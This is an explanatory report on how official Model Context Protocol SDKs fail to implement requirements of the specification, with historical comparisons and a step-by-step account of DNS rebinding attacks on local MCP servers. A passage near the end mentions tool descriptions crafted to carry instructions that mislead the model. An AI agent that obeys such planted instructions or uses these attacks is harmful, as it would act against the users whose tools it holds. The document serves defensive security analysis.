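# Unimplemented specification requirements as a security risk in AI agent tool protocols

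## How MCP works and what it means for a requirement to go unimplemented

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which an AI application can use tools and data that other programs provide. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and other AI companies have since adopted it. Its specification defines which messages the two ends of a connection may exchange, in what form and under what conditions. Many developers build on an official software development kit (SDK), a library that implements the protocol in one programming language, instead of implementing the specification themselves. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement of 28 July, developers download the four best-supported SDKs close to half a billion times a month.

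If an SDK leaves out a check that the specification calls for, every application built on that SDK also lacks the check, unless the application's developer noticed and added one. Reviewing the application's own source code will not reveal the problem, because the missing code belongs in the SDK.

### One tool call from start to finish

A tool call involves a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's machine or on the internet. The host runs a separate client to hold the connection to each server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation and enforces consent, while each server gets only the information it needs and cannot see into the other servers.

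Suppose a user asks about the weather in New York and the host is connected to a weather server. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. In the worked example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the reply contains a tool named `get_weather`, with a one-line description and a schema that requires a location as text. The host combines the tools from all its servers into one registry that the language model can access. The model picks `get_weather` and fills in "New York". The host routes that choice to the right client, which sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the argument. The server returns a short text with the weather, 72°F and partly cloudy. The host adds this text to the model's context, and the model uses it to write its answer.

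Text from the server reaches the model twice in this exchange, first as the tool's description and then as the tool's output. The server often comes from a third party that the host does not control. The receiver's SDK is normally the first MCP code to handle a message.

Each MCP message is a JSON-RPC 2.0 object. JSON-RPC is a convention for calling functions in another program through structured text. A request contains an identifier, a method name such as `tools/call`, and usually some parameters. The response repeats the identifier and contains either a result or an error. A notification has no identifier, and the receiver must not respond to it. Servers use notifications to report events such as a change in their list of tools.

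These objects travel over one of two transports. With stdio, the server runs as a process on the same machine as the client, and they exchange messages through its standard input and output. With Streamable HTTP, the client posts messages to a web address, where one server typically handles many clients. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) says that HTTP implementations should follow the protocol's authorization framework, while stdio implementations should not, and should take their credentials from the local environment.

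Not every client or server supports every feature, so each side declares its capabilities. Until July 2026, they did this once, in an opening handshake. The client sent its protocol version, identity and capabilities, the server replied with its own, and the client confirmed. The July 2026 revision removed the handshake. Every request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a client may send a `server/discover` request to get the server's capabilities in advance.

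When a client or server declares its capabilities, the other side must stay within them. For example, elicitation lets a server request information from the user, either in form mode or in URL mode, which sends the user to a web address. A server must not send a URL-mode request to a client that has declared only form mode. Such a request can be valid JSON and still violate the specification.

### Where the SDK sits

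The MCP specification consists of a schema and prose pages, and an SDK has to implement both. The schema defines each message's fields, which of them are required, and what values they may take. The project maintains the schema in TypeScript and generates a JSON Schema from it. The prose pages cover what a schema cannot easily express, such as the order of messages and the duties of each party.

*MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard path of an incoming message through the two most popular SDKs, for Python and TypeScript. The SDK decodes the JSON, parses it into a typed object, applies its session checks and passes the object to the application. To parse messages, the SDKs use validation libraries, Pydantic in Python and Zod in TypeScript. Both libraries can enforce ranges, formats and required fields, but only where the SDK's types specify them. Separate client, server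 and session code is responsible for capability rules and message order. An application developer might reasonably assume that any message that reaches the application complies with the specification.

### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

MCP takes its requirement keywords from internet standards. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines them. MUST means an absolute requirement. SHOULD means a recommendation that an implementer may have good reason to ignore in particular circumstances, after understanding and weighing the full implications. MAY means something is optional. The document also warns that failing to implement a MUST or a SHOULD can affect security in very subtle ways, and that most implementers will have missed the discussions that produced a specification.

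The front page of the November 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), gives keywords such as MUST and SHOULD their special meaning only when they are in capitals. The same page uses a lower-case "must" in its principle that hosts obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking a tool, so on a strict reading this is not a requirement. The page then states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level, and lists what implementors SHOULD do instead.

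Many MUSTs apply only to implementations that use a given feature or transport. For example, a server must declare the tools capability only if it supports tools. MCP also lets a server mark tool parameters for copying into HTTP headers. Clients on Streamable HTTP must reject a tool whose markings are invalid, but clients on stdio may ignore the markings.

*Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) sorts the 275 clauses of the June 2025 revision along these lines into 59 unconditional MUSTs, 78 conditional MUSTs and 138 weaker clauses. It groups the conditional MUSTs with the optional clauses, since an implementation can legitimately avoid them by never entering the situation they govern. By this count, 78.5% of the clauses are optional.

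That is reasonable for a single application but seems doubtful for an SDK. A library that offers an HTTP transport should implement all the HTTP clauses, because any application built on it may use HTTP. For an SDK with the full range of features, 137 of the 275 clauses are binding, or about half. Yang and colleagues illustrate the conditional MUST with a rule that HTTP servers implement the OAuth 2.0 login standard. That example is now awkward, because the current revision of MCP only recommends its authorization framework.

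### The gap as a set difference

Sun and colleagues give the problem an exact definition. Let C be the set of constraints that the specification declares, and let V be the subset of C that a given SDK enforces. The conformance gap is whatever is left of C after taking V away:

Gap = C \ V

C has a structural part, which comes from the schema, and a behavioural part, which comes from the prose. Each structural constraint is a list of four entries: the type of message, the place within it, the kind of constraint, and the expected value. The six kinds of constraint are requiredness, fixed value, permitted set of values, numeric range, format and length.

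One small field shows how this works. MCP has a feature called sampling, through which a server can request a completion from the host's language model. The request may include preferences about which model to use, and one of these, `costPriority`, expresses how much cost should count. The schema restricts it to numbers from 0 to 1. So C contains the entry

(ModelPreferences, costPriority, range, [0, 1])

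In version 1.26.0 of the Python SDK, the matching field has the type `float | None`, which allows any floating-point number or no value and includes neither bound. The range constraint is therefore missing from V and is part of the gap. To confirm this, Sun and colleagues passed 1001.0 to the SDK's constructor, which accepted it.

In the Model Context Protocol reference pages for the Python SDK, the range appears only in the comment beneath the field, which explains that 0 means cost is unimportant and 1 makes it the most important factor. The comment has no effect on the validator. Python can enforce such a range. In Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, a later reference for the same SDK, a comparable field for the priority of a piece of content has bounds of 0 and 1 in its type. The TypeScript SDK enforces the bounds that the Python SDK drops.

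`costPriority` matters little because the preferences are advisory and the client may ignore them. The July 2026 revision also deprecated sampling as a whole, although the feature will keep working for at least twelve months. If a host used the number as a weight in a formula, cost might outweigh every other consideration, which is probably the worst that could happen. Because the gap is defined as a set, its size doesn't reflect severity. A missing bound on an advisory number adds one to the total, just as a missing check on an access token does.

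The total also depends on what goes into C. Sun and colleagues take only mandatory rules from the prose. Yang and colleagues also include SHOULD and MAY clauses, and count each missing one as a non-implementation. A server library that never sends a notice the specification only recommends would therefore have a defect by Yang and colleagues' count but not by Sun and colleagues', so their totals are hard to compare, even for the same SDK.

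### Five ways for a requirement to go missing

The definition records that a constraint is absent without recording how it came to be absent, and the repair depends on how. The known cases fall into five classes:

1. A mandatory check left out. The SDK function that guards elicitation requests tests whether the client supports elicitation, but not whether it supports the mode in question.
2. An optional behaviour left out. The Python SDK sends clients no notice when a server's list of prompts or resources changes.
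3. Code that exists but is off by default or never runs. The Python SDK defines a method for announcing a new tool list, `send_tool_list_changed`, but `add_tool`, the function that changes the list, never calls it.
4. A constraint lost when the schema becomes SDK types. `costPriority` loses its range.
5. A duty passed to the application developer without a usable hook. The specification recommends a configurable frequency for pings, the messages that test whether the other side is still alive, and the Python SDK has no setting for it.

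The first two classes differ mainly in what the SDK's maintainers are obliged to do. Under Bradner's definition, they may choose not to implement a SHOULD if they have thought it through. An outsider can rarely tell whether they did, because the code looks the same whether they left the requirement out after careful thought or by oversight.

In an example of the third class, Yang and colleagues found that the TypeScript SDK does call its equivalent method when a tool changes, so the notice is sent automatically in one language, while a server's developer has to remember to send it in the other. The class also includes protections that are fully implemented but off by default, such as the Origin checks behind the first SDK security advisories.

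Requirements lost in translation to the SDK can be harder to spot than a missing range. Sun and colleagues describe a field that the schema requires the sender to include. If a message arrives without it, the SDK fills in a default value, and the object that reaches the application is identical to one from a sender who had supplied that value. The application therefore cannot detect the violation. In another common case, the schema requires a URI, such as a web address, but the SDK accepts any string, so a malformed value can reach code that displays it, stores it or tries to fetch it.

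The fifth class is easy to confuse with reasonable delegation. The Model Context Protocol (2026) architecture overview states that SDKs "abstract away many concerns". Some concerns still have to stay with the application. For example, SDK developers cannot know how often a particular deployment should send pings, but they can provide a setting for the frequency. Without that setting, the application developer has to build around the SDK to follow the recommendation.

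### Ordinary bugs and specification flaws

An ordinary implementation bug is code that is present but wrong. The Python SDK would have such a bug if it compared `costPriority` with the wrong upper limit, such as 10. The set definition does not distinguish this from an omission, because an SDK with the wrong limit still fails to enforce the right one, which leaves the constraint in C \ V. The distinction matters because people look for wrong code and missing code in different ways. Yang and colleagues use "normal bug" differently, for an omission that gives an attacker control over neither the content nor the timing of a message.

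With a specification flaw, the rule that would have prevented the harm is missing from C, so an SDK can enforce every clause and still leave its users exposed. Before July 2026, for example, MCP did not require a client to verify the issuer (the identity of the authorization server that grants an access token) when a login response came back. The July revision added that requirement to close what the maintainers call a mix-up hole. A change like this moves the problem from one category to another. When the rule took effect, C grew by one element, and any SDK without the check acquired a gap even though its code had not changed.

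### Finding, attributing and fixing

Users usually notice a bug when a feature misbehaves, but an SDK that fails to reject illegal messages works normally as long as every message is legal. Code reviewers can also miss the omission, because there is no faulty line to notice. To find it, they have to start from the specification and look for the code that implements each clause.

How hard it is to find an unimplemented requirement depends on its class. Finding constraints lost in translation is nearly mechanical, because a program can compare the constraints in the schema with those in the SDK's types. Code that never runs can be found by looking for functions without callers. Yang and colleagues indexed every function an SDK defines and every call it makes, and found that the notice method for tools had no caller. Checks that nobody wrote are harder to identify, since the investigator has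 to establish that nothing in the library does the job. Sun and colleagues had a language model read extracts of SDK code for missing checks, and it flagged one extract for accepting requests before the opening handshake was complete. When they ran a real session, an outer layer of the SDK that was not in the extract rejected the request with an error.

A negative test, which sends something forbidden and checks whether the SDK refuses it, is therefore more convincing evidence. MCP's official test suite mostly sent well-formed input, which largely explains why it missed these gaps.

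It is also hard to tell from outside whether a fault lies in the SDK or in the server's own code. If a public server accepts a malformed address, the SDK may lack the check, or the server's code may be at fault. If the server rejects the address, the SDK may still lack the check, because the developer may have added one to make up for it. A client built on an SDK may also block the bad value before sending it, which makes the server appear to pass. Sun and colleagues got around these problems by sending raw HTTP requests to live servers and by testing the SDKs' validators directly.

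Some repairs take much more work than others. A lost range needs one annotation in the SDK, and every application gets it with the next upgrade, though applications that have been sending bad values will start to fail. A missing check needs new code in the library, while an unused method only needs a call added. Turning on a protection that was off by default takes a one-line change, but it can break deployments that relied on the old behaviour. Maintainers may refuse to add an optional behaviour, which leaves a stronger clause in the specification or extra code in each application as the alternatives. For a missing hook, the SDK has to offer the setting and each developer then has to use it, so upgrading alone does not fix the problem. A specification flaw takes longest to fix because the rule has to be written before any SDK can implement it.

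These classes overlap. Yang and colleagues trace the missing notices for prompts and resources to the same cause as the missing notice for tools, so the example under the second class could also go under the third. A login check in the Python SDK is even harder to classify. MCP requires clients to send a server only access tokens issued by that server's own authorization server. The SDK's `is_token_valid` function checks that a token exists and has not expired, but not who issued it. This could be a missing mandatory check or, given the function's name, an incorrect implementation. The fix is the same either way, and the maintainers gave the issue their highest priority.

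It can also be unclear whether the SDK or the application is responsible for meeting a requirement. The clauses address "clients" and "servers", but in practice each of those is partly SDK and partly application. Under the current revision, Model Context Protocol servers must validate all tool inputs, implement access controls, limit the rate of tool calls and sanitize their outputs. Which users may call which tool depends on the application, so the application has to handle access control, and the SDK needs to provide a hook at most. An SDK can check inputs against a tool's schema for every application. Either could limit the rate of calls, and the clause does not assign that duty, so it is unclear whether an SDK without a rate limiter has a gap.

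## What earlier protocols showed about omitted checks, 1997 to 2023

Internet engineers were dealing with unimplemented requirements long before MCP. Bradner warned in 1997 that the security effects of ignoring a requirement "may be very subtle", and advised specification writers to explain what could go wrong. He also advised them to use words like MUST sparingly, only for rules that implementations need in order to work together or that limit behaviour that could cause harm.

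None of this settles who must write the check when an application uses a protocol through several layers of other people's code. Between 2012 and 2020, three groups of researchers studied widely used software that was missing a check, and the reason it was missing differed in each case.

### Certificate checks that nobody made

SSL, the forerunner of today's TLS, encrypts a connection and lets the client confirm which server is at the other end. The server presents a certificate, and the client must check in particular that a chain of signatures links the certificate to an authority the client already trusts, and that the name in the certificate matches the site the client meant to reach. Without the name check, an attacker can pose as a bank using a genuine certificate for any domain the attacker owns.

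*HTTP Over TLS* (Rescorla, 2000), which specifies how to run web traffic over such a connection, requires the name check. In the copy on the HTTP Working Group's site, a client that knows the hostname "MUST check it against the server's identity", unless it has other information about which server to expect. The rule applies to "the client", as MCP's clauses do, but a client in 2012 might consist of four or five layers of software.

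*The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, 2012) examined how programs other than browsers checked a certificate's chain of signatures and whether its name matched the server's. OpenSSL, a widely used SSL library, verified the chain but left the name check to the application, because web, directory and other protocols define a matching name differently. Java's SSL library compared names through some of its interfaces, but a lower-level one silently skipped the comparison if a field was empty. A warning about this was deep inside the reference guide.

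The developers of version 3 of Apache HttpClient, a Java library for web requests, used the lower-level interface and didn't add the comparison. Codehaus XFire, a library for calling web services, used HttpClient, and Amazon's Java library for managing rented servers used XFire. Every program built on Amazon's library therefore accepted a certificate for the wrong site, because of code missing three layers below the program's own code.

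In Amazon's and PayPal's payment libraries for PHP, by contrast, the developers switched off a check that worked. The cURL library's option for name checking took a number, and the default of 2 meant a full comparison. The developers set the option to "true", which PHP converted to 1. At that setting, cURL only checked that the certificate contained some name. Georgiev and colleagues called the interface "almost perversely bad". Stenberg (2012) attributed the remark to this one option in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, a message to the cURL mailing list about the paper.

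To find these faults, Georgiev and colleagues gave programs false network addresses that led them to a simulated attacker's server. The server offered three certificates: a self-signed one with the right name, a self-signed one with a wrong name, and a genuine one issued to a different domain, AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us. If a program connected anyway, the researchers read or decompiled its code to find out why. They name dozens of affected products, including Chase's Android banking app and four shopping-cart packages. The list is reliable because they confirmed each vulnerability by experiment, but they give no total or failure rate. In many cases, they concluded, the developers had plainly never tested a certificate that should be rejected, though one such test would have exposed the fault.

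Version 4 of HttpClient fixed the problem by comparing names, but it was also a major redesign, and several years later XFire and similar libraries still shipped with version 3.1, which did not compare them.

### Login SDKs with unwritten rules

In *Explicating SDKs*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2013) studied three SDKs for signing users in: Facebook's PHP SDK, Microsoft's Live Connect and the Windows 8 Authentication Broker. Most of the applications they tested were insecure, largely because a safe login, unlike certificate checking, depended on steps that no documentation mentioned.

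Live Connect provides the simplest example. An app on the user's device asks Microsoft's login service for an access token, a string that lets its holder read certain data about the user. The app sends the token back to the service and receives the user's name and ID. This works as a login if the app runs only on the device. But many apps also have a server, and a developer could easily have the app pass the token to that server, which would then look up the user. Any other app on the device could then get its own token for the same user, send it to the server and enter the user's account. To prevent this, the server needed to check which app the token was for. Microsoft's guide described the device-only case without making clear that the same logic was unsafe with a server.

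Finding such assumptions took the two lead authors six months each. They translated the SDKs into a form that a verification tool could analyse, and modelled the login services and client software from their observed behaviour. They added a stand-in for any application that a developer could write within the documented rules, and an attacker who remembered every secret they received. The tool searched for a sequence of calls, up to five rounds long, that would break a security property, for example by tying one user's identity to another user's session. Each time it found one, the researchers either corrected the model or wrote down an assumption that ruled the sequence out. When the tool found no more such sequences, the listed assumptions were the developer's unwritten duties. A second set of models, which covered sequences of any length, found no serious case that the first had missed.

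Some of these duties would have been very hard to guess. In Facebook's SDK, a page that called `getUser` also had to call `getAccessToken` afterwards. Otherwise, an attacker could attach their own user ID to a session that still held the victim's access token. Facebook added a check to the SDK so that developers no longer had to know about this. In Microsoft's Live Connect, a sample function contained only a comment telling developers to save a token with "the user id on the site". Microsoft meant the site's own user ID, but a reasonable developer could take it to mean the Microsoft user ID. That reading created a vulnerability, and Microsoft rewrote the comment.

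Wang and colleagues then tested published applications for three of the flaws. Of 27 Windows 8 apps, 21 accepted another app's token as a login. Six of seven sites on the Heroku hosting platform let an attacker plant a session ID in the victim's browser, and 14 of 21 PHP websites let an attacker attach their own Facebook identity to the victim's session. These are small samples drawn from app-store and web searches, so the proportions are not reliable estimates. But most developers in each sample made the same mistake, which is hard to attribute to individual carelessness.

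A member of the working group for OAuth, the standard behind these logins, regarded the token problem as a vulnerability in the protocol. Wang and colleagues disagreed, since OAuth can be used safely with a server, and blamed an unclear assumption about how to use the SDK. The working group added a section on the misuse to the OAuth 2.0 specification, which had not previously stated the duty to prevent it.

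### Bluetooth devices that reconnect without proof

Bluetooth Low Energy connects phones to small devices such as fitness trackers and door locks. The phone is the client and the tracker is the server. When they first connect, they may pair, which gives them a shared key. If the tracker goes out of range and comes back, the phone can use the key to confirm that it is the same tracker.

*BLESA* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2020) analysed this reconnection with ProVerif, a tool that looks for attacks by someone who can read, block and forge messages. It found that authentication was optional and that the server decided whether to use it, so the phone could not require it. The specification also allowed paired devices to use either of two procedures. In the reactive procedure, the phone requests data unencrypted and turns on encryption only if the tracker returns an error saying it is required,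 so an attacker posing as the tracker can send false data instead of the error. In the proactive procedure, the phone turns on encryption before requesting any data, and disconnects or pairs again if that fails. ProVerif found no attack on the proactive procedure.

The researchers then recorded the traffic of four client platforms. The Linux tool `gatttool` used the reactive procedure, which complies with the specification but is vulnerable. Android and iOS used the proactive procedure but kept communicating unencrypted when encryption failed. Only Windows followed the proactive procedure completely. Wu and colleagues suspect that the specification confused the developers of the Android and iOS code. One passage calls for the device to pair again after a failure, while another, 1,650 pages later, allows unencrypted packets when a key is missing.

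The researchers examined 12 devices, 10 of which did not support authentication at the Bluetooth layer at all. Of 127 Android apps that exchanged data with such devices, only 41 contained a call to start pairing. Purdue University's *Bluetooth Reconnection Flaw Could Lead to Spoofing Attacks* (2020) estimates that the flaw could affect more than a billion devices and 16,000 apps. Those apps are not necessarily vulnerable, because an app that encrypts or authenticates its own data is safe even if the Bluetooth layer does neither. The team demonstrated the attack on a Linux laptop and on a Google phone, where the app for a fitness ring displayed a battery level of 0% instead of the true 43%. Apple had fixed its software by June 2020, but the researchers' Android 10 phone was still vulnerable.

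### The robustness principle and the case against it

Network engineers have sometimes considered it a virtue to accept bad messages. The robustness principle, that a program should be strict about what it sends but "liberal in its receiving behavior", goes back to the 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol. The sentence before it in the specification notes that people might interpret the text differently. If careful programmers could do so, a program that rejected every unexpected message would often fail to communicate.

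In *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), an Internet Architecture Board document, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue that accepting incorrect messages does damage over time. If a program sends a slightly wrong message and receivers accept it, the program's author gets no error that would reveal the mistake. As other programs copy the mistake or make allowances for it, it becomes part of the protocol in practice, and a new receiver that follows the specification strictly fails to work with programs that make it. Some TLS servers, for example, dropped the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty extension. The specification allowed such messages, but so many of these servers were in use that client developers had to avoid sending them.

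Strictness also reinforces itself, because if most existing programs reject errors, the developer of a new one quickly discovers its errors and fixes them. Thomson and Schinazi therefore recommend explicit error messages and regular revision of both specification and code. Sometimes the specification has to change. BGP, the protocol that networks use to exchange routes, required a router to reset its session after an invalid update. Few implementers complied, and many deployed routers did something milder, such as dropping the affected route. In 2015 a new standard adopted that practice with precise rules.

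The document acknowledges that its argument has limits. The argument assumes that people can update their software, but many cheap Bluetooth devices never receive an update. The board's approval was "broad but not unanimous" because some engineers doubted that the advice applied in every situation.

The robustness principle does not excuse a missing security check, even when read generously. Thomson and Schinazi distinguish tolerating unexpected input from resisting attack. They treat resistance as necessary, meaning that invalid input must never let a sender do something otherwise forbidden. Rejecting a certificate for the wrong site is part of resisting attack. An out-of-range `costPriority` in MCP is closer to the unexpected input that the principle was about.

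### What carries over to MCP

An MCP SDK that lacks a check is liberal in what it accepts, whether or not anyone decided that it should be. The longer the check is missing, the more applications will depend on its absence and break when the maintainers add it. Thomson and Schinazi hold early implementations to a stricter standard because everything built later has to work with them. The HttpClient case also shows that a gap can remain after the SDK is repaired.

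The project that publishes the MCP specification also publishes official SDKs in many languages, so it can change a rule and the code together. The OAuth working group could only publish text and hope that Facebook and Microsoft acted on it. But each MCP rule must be implemented separately in each language, and the implementations can diverge, as they did over `costPriority`.

The specification also changes quickly, with revisions in June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026. Thomson and Schinazi advise frequent revision for a young protocol, but it also keeps creating new gaps between the specification and its implementations. Slower revision would not necessarily help, because the rule on hostnames was twelve years old when Georgiev and colleagues found that much software ignored it.

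The largest difference between MCP and these earlier protocols is the language model. When the fitness ring's app accepted false data, it showed a wrong number to a person, who might have noticed that the ring was listed as both at 0% and finished charging. In MCP, the model may choose its next tool call based on a server's text, so a fault that would only display wrong data elsewhere can lead to an action. A malicious server may not even need a fault, because a tool description can satisfy every rule about types, lengths and formats and still contain instructions meant to mislead the model. Adding a missing check to an MCP SDK may therefore leave an easier attack available, whereas adding the name check to HttpClient would have stopped the attack that Georgiev and colleagues carried out.

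## Origin checks left off by default and the first SDK advisories, 2024 to early 2026

Several early advisories for the official MCP SDKs concerned a flaw that let a web page open in the user's browser connect to an MCP server on the same machine and call its tools directly. The attacker did not have to mislead a language model first, as a malicious MCP server usually must. The specification required a check that would have stopped this. The TypeScript and Python SDKs contained such a check, but it was off unless a developer turned it on.

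### Four revisions in just over a year

The first revision of MCP, dated 5 November 2024, had no authorization framework. It left authentication entirely to implementers, according to *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026).

The 26 March 2025 revision added a framework based on the OAuth 2.1 login standard. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, it also replaced the original HTTP transport with Streamable HTTP and introduced batching, which let a sender combine several JSON-RPC messages into one.

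Twelve weeks later, on 18 June, the next revision removed batching. Its changelog, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), lists several new security requirements. MCP servers became OAuth "resource servers", which accept tokens issued by an authorization server and publish information that lets clients find that authorization server. Clients had to name the service they wanted a token for, so that a malicious server could not obtain one that worked elsewhere. The project also published a page of security best practices.

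The Model Context Protocol changelog for 25 November 2025, also titled *Key Changes* (2025), lists fewer new requirements. Servers could request further permissions as they needed them, and the project recommended a new way for clients to register with authorization servers. The revision also introduced URL-mode elicitation and SDK tiers with requirements for feature support and maintenance.

Each SDK team had to implement these changes in its own language while still supporting older clients and servers. For the March revision alone, Hermes MCP's *MCP Protocol Upgrade Guide*, a plan for an independent Elixir library, lists the authorization framework, a breaking change of transport, batching, tool annotations and audio, all to be added while keeping backward compatibility. The protocol dropped batching three months later, which probably discouraged teams from implementing new features promptly.

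The Origin rule hardly changed between revisions, so the pace of revision doesn't explain the missing checks. The first revision's transport page, as the project now publishes it, states that "Servers MUST validate the Origin header on all incoming connections" to prevent DNS rebinding (Model Context Protocol, 2024). The rule was still a MUST while the March 2025 revision was in force, and it remained one in the revisions of June 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The only real change came in November 2025, when Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) specified that a server must answer an invalid Origin with HTTP 403 "Forbidden". The changelog lists this as a minor clarification.

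Two related measures in the same list are only SHOULDs. A local server should listen on the machine's own address, not every network interface, and servers should authenticate all connections.

### How a web page reaches a server on the user's machine

A server that listens only on 127.0.0.1 (localhost) accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, so its developer might reasonably decide it needs no password. But the browser is one of those programs, and it runs code from every site the user visits.

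The browser's same-origin rule normally limits what this code can do. An origin is the combination of a scheme such as `http`, a host name and a port. A script can send some kinds of request to another origin, but it can't read the reply unless that origin permits it. Without the replies, a page at `attacker.example` can't find out which tools a local MCP server offers or see what they return.

DNS rebinding defeats the rule by changing which machine a name refers to. Suppose the user has an MCP server without authentication on port 3000:

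1. The user opens `http://attacker.example:3000`. The browser looks up the name in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. The attacker controls the DNS records for that name, and the lookup returns the address of the attacker's web server, marked as valid for only a few seconds.
2. The browser loads the page and runs its script.
3. The attacker changes the DNS record to 127.0.0.1.
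4. The script sends a request to `http://attacker.example:3000/mcp`. The browser looks the name up again and connects to the user's own MCP server.
5. The scheme, name and port are the same as before, so the browser lets the script read the reply. The script can now list the server's tools and call them.

The same-origin rule does not help because it compares names, while the attacker has changed only the address behind the name.

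The local server can still detect the attack from the request's headers. The Host header contains the name that the browser was told to contact, here `attacker.example:3000` instead of `localhost:3000` or `127.0.0.1:3000`. A POST request, which is how MCP clients send messages, also has an Origin header with the origin of the page that sent it. A page's script can't change either header, so the server only needs to check them against a list of permitted values and refuse everything else. Desktop clients usually send no Origin header, and the November 2025 wording allows for this by requiring a refusal only if the header is present and invalid.

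DNS rebinding was known long before MCP appeared. APNIC's *State of DNS rebinding in 2023* (2023), by Roger Meyer of the security firm NCC Group, traces forms of the attack back to 1996. By 2023 Chrome had a partial defence. Before passing on a request from a public site to a private address, it sent a preliminary request and continued only if the target replied that it allowed outside access. NCC Group's researchers bypassed this check with the address 0.0.0.0, which reaches localhost on Linux and macOS, and the whole attack took about three seconds. Browsers have changed since, but server developers can't assume that every user's browser blocks the attack.

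### A protection that developers had to switch on

In May 2025 a contributor proposed a check for the TypeScript SDK in *Implement DNS Rebinding Protections per spec* (ddworken, 2025). The contributor left it disabled by default to avoid breaking existing applications, and called this "a good first step" towards having it on by default. The patch included documentation urging developers to enable the check for any server they ran locally.

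The switch, `enableDnsRebindingProtection`, was separate from the lists of permitted hosts and origins, so a developer could fill in the lists and still have no protection if the switch was off. One test in the patch fills in both lists, leaves the switch off, sends a request from `evil.com` and confirms that the SDK does not apply the lists.

The same contributor's patch for the Java SDK, *Add support for DNS rebinding protections* (ddworken, 2025), met more resistance. In the discussion, a maintainer argued that the SDK should enable the check even if that broke applications, because the specification stated the requirement as a MUST. ddworken saw a good case for this but wanted a separate change, coordinated across all the SDKs.

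Another participant thought the specification had chosen the wrong header. Browsers sometimes omit Origin, while the Host header reveals a rebound name. ddworken agreed that Host mattered most, but defended the Origin check as a second layer that also blocks cross-site request forgery, in which a page sends a harmful request straight to another site and doesn't need to read the reply. The patch was still waiting for approval in mid-July 2025.

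Checking the Host header is enough to stop DNS rebinding, but not forged cross-site requests. A forged request to `localhost:3000` has the correct Host header, so only the Origin header shows where it came from.

### The advisories of December 2025 and their successors

On 2 December 2025 the missing default became an official vulnerability in both SDKs. *CVE-2025-66414 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), covers the TypeScript SDK before version 1.24.0. An attack required an HTTP server running on localhost without authentication, a developer who had not turned the protection on, and a user who visited a malicious site. The site could then call the server's tools and read its resources on the user's behalf. Servers using stdio were not affected.

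GitHub rated the flaw 7.6 out of 10, or "high", on version 4.0 of CVSS, the usual severity scale. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) gives it 8.1 on the older version 3.1. These scores describe what an attacker could do once the conditions were met, not how many servers met them.

The advisory also notes that MCP's security guidance recommends against running HTTP servers locally without authentication. The point is valid, because a rebound page has no access token to present. But authentication was a SHOULD and the Origin check a MUST, so a developer who relied on the defaults had disregarded a recommendation, while the SDK had left out a requirement. The developers of the payment libraries that Georgiev and colleagues examined broke cURL's safe default by setting an option wrongly, whereas developers using the SDK were exposed if they did nothing.

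It is less clear whether the SDK itself violated the specification. The clause applies to "servers", and a server's developer could comply by enabling the check. The database classifies the weakness as an insecure default, which fits that reading. But few developers probably knew about the requirement, and the SDK could have made the check automatic from the start, as later versions did.

Upgrading did not protect every server. In TypeScript, version 1.24.0 turned the protection on for servers created with the helper function `createMcpExpressApp()` and bound to localhost. Developers who configured Express, a web framework, themselves had to add a Host check by hand. NVD's *CVE-2025-66416 Detail* describes the Python counterpart, which has the same score and date and was fixed in version 1.23.0. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1617* (2026), that fix covers servers that run on localhost and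 are built with FastMCP, the SDK's simpler interface. Servers built on the SDK's lower-level classes still need explicit settings.

The Go SDK's fix depended less on how a developer had built the server. *Add automatic DNS rebinding protection for localhost servers* (pcarleton, 2026) proposed a check that runs whenever a connection arrives through localhost and refuses any request whose Host header isn't a localhost name. Existing servers get the check without code changes, and developers who don't want it have to disable it explicitly. If a reverse proxy, a program that forwards outside traffic to the server, runs on the same machine and keeps the original Host header, the SDK rejects legitimate requests. The patch passed two tests from MCP's official suite, including one that checks that the server rejects a request with a foreign Host header.

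Maintainers merged the patch in February 2026 and released it that month in version 1.4.0. It checked Host but not Origin, so it stopped rebinding without doing what the clause literally required. pkg.go.dev (2026), the Go package index, lists another vulnerability in version 1.4.0, "cross-site tool execution" on HTTP servers without authorization. ddworken had wanted the Origin check to prevent this kind of attack.

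The Java SDK's advisory followed on 7 April 2026, again with a score of 7.6, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-35568 Detail* (2026). The fuller text in Mondoo's *GHSA-8jxr-pr72-r468* is blunter than the December advisories, stating that the SDK did no Origin validation before version 1.0.0, "in violation of the MCP specification". Servers built on Java web frameworks that made the check themselves were not vulnerable.

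SDKs in other languages had the same omission. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-42559* records that the Rust SDK did not validate Host before version 1.4.0, and Rapid7's *CVE-2026-63118* records that the Ruby SDK validated neither header before 0.23.0. In total, six official SDKs had some version of this gap, which is hard to attribute to one team's oversight. Compatibility also remained an obstacle. MCP Toolbox for Databases, a ready-made server, added an option to set permitted hosts in version 0.25.0, but Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624* shows that the default still allowed every host, with a warning at startup, to avoid breaking existing installations.

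### The transport that the guard did not cover

The Python SDK also had a transport for WebSocket, a type of connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time. Its function `websocket_server()` accepted connections without checking the Host or Origin header. The SDK's other HTTP-based transports could run the guard from the December fix, but `websocket_server()` was not connected to it and had no setting that let developers turn it on.

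Browsers send an Origin header when a page opens a WebSocket to another site, but they don't apply the same-origin policy to the replies. Any page could therefore connect to the local server by its real address, without DNS rebinding, then complete the MCP handshake and call tools. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3483* (2026), some browsers ask the user before letting a public page connect to a local address, but this is not a substitute for a check on the server.

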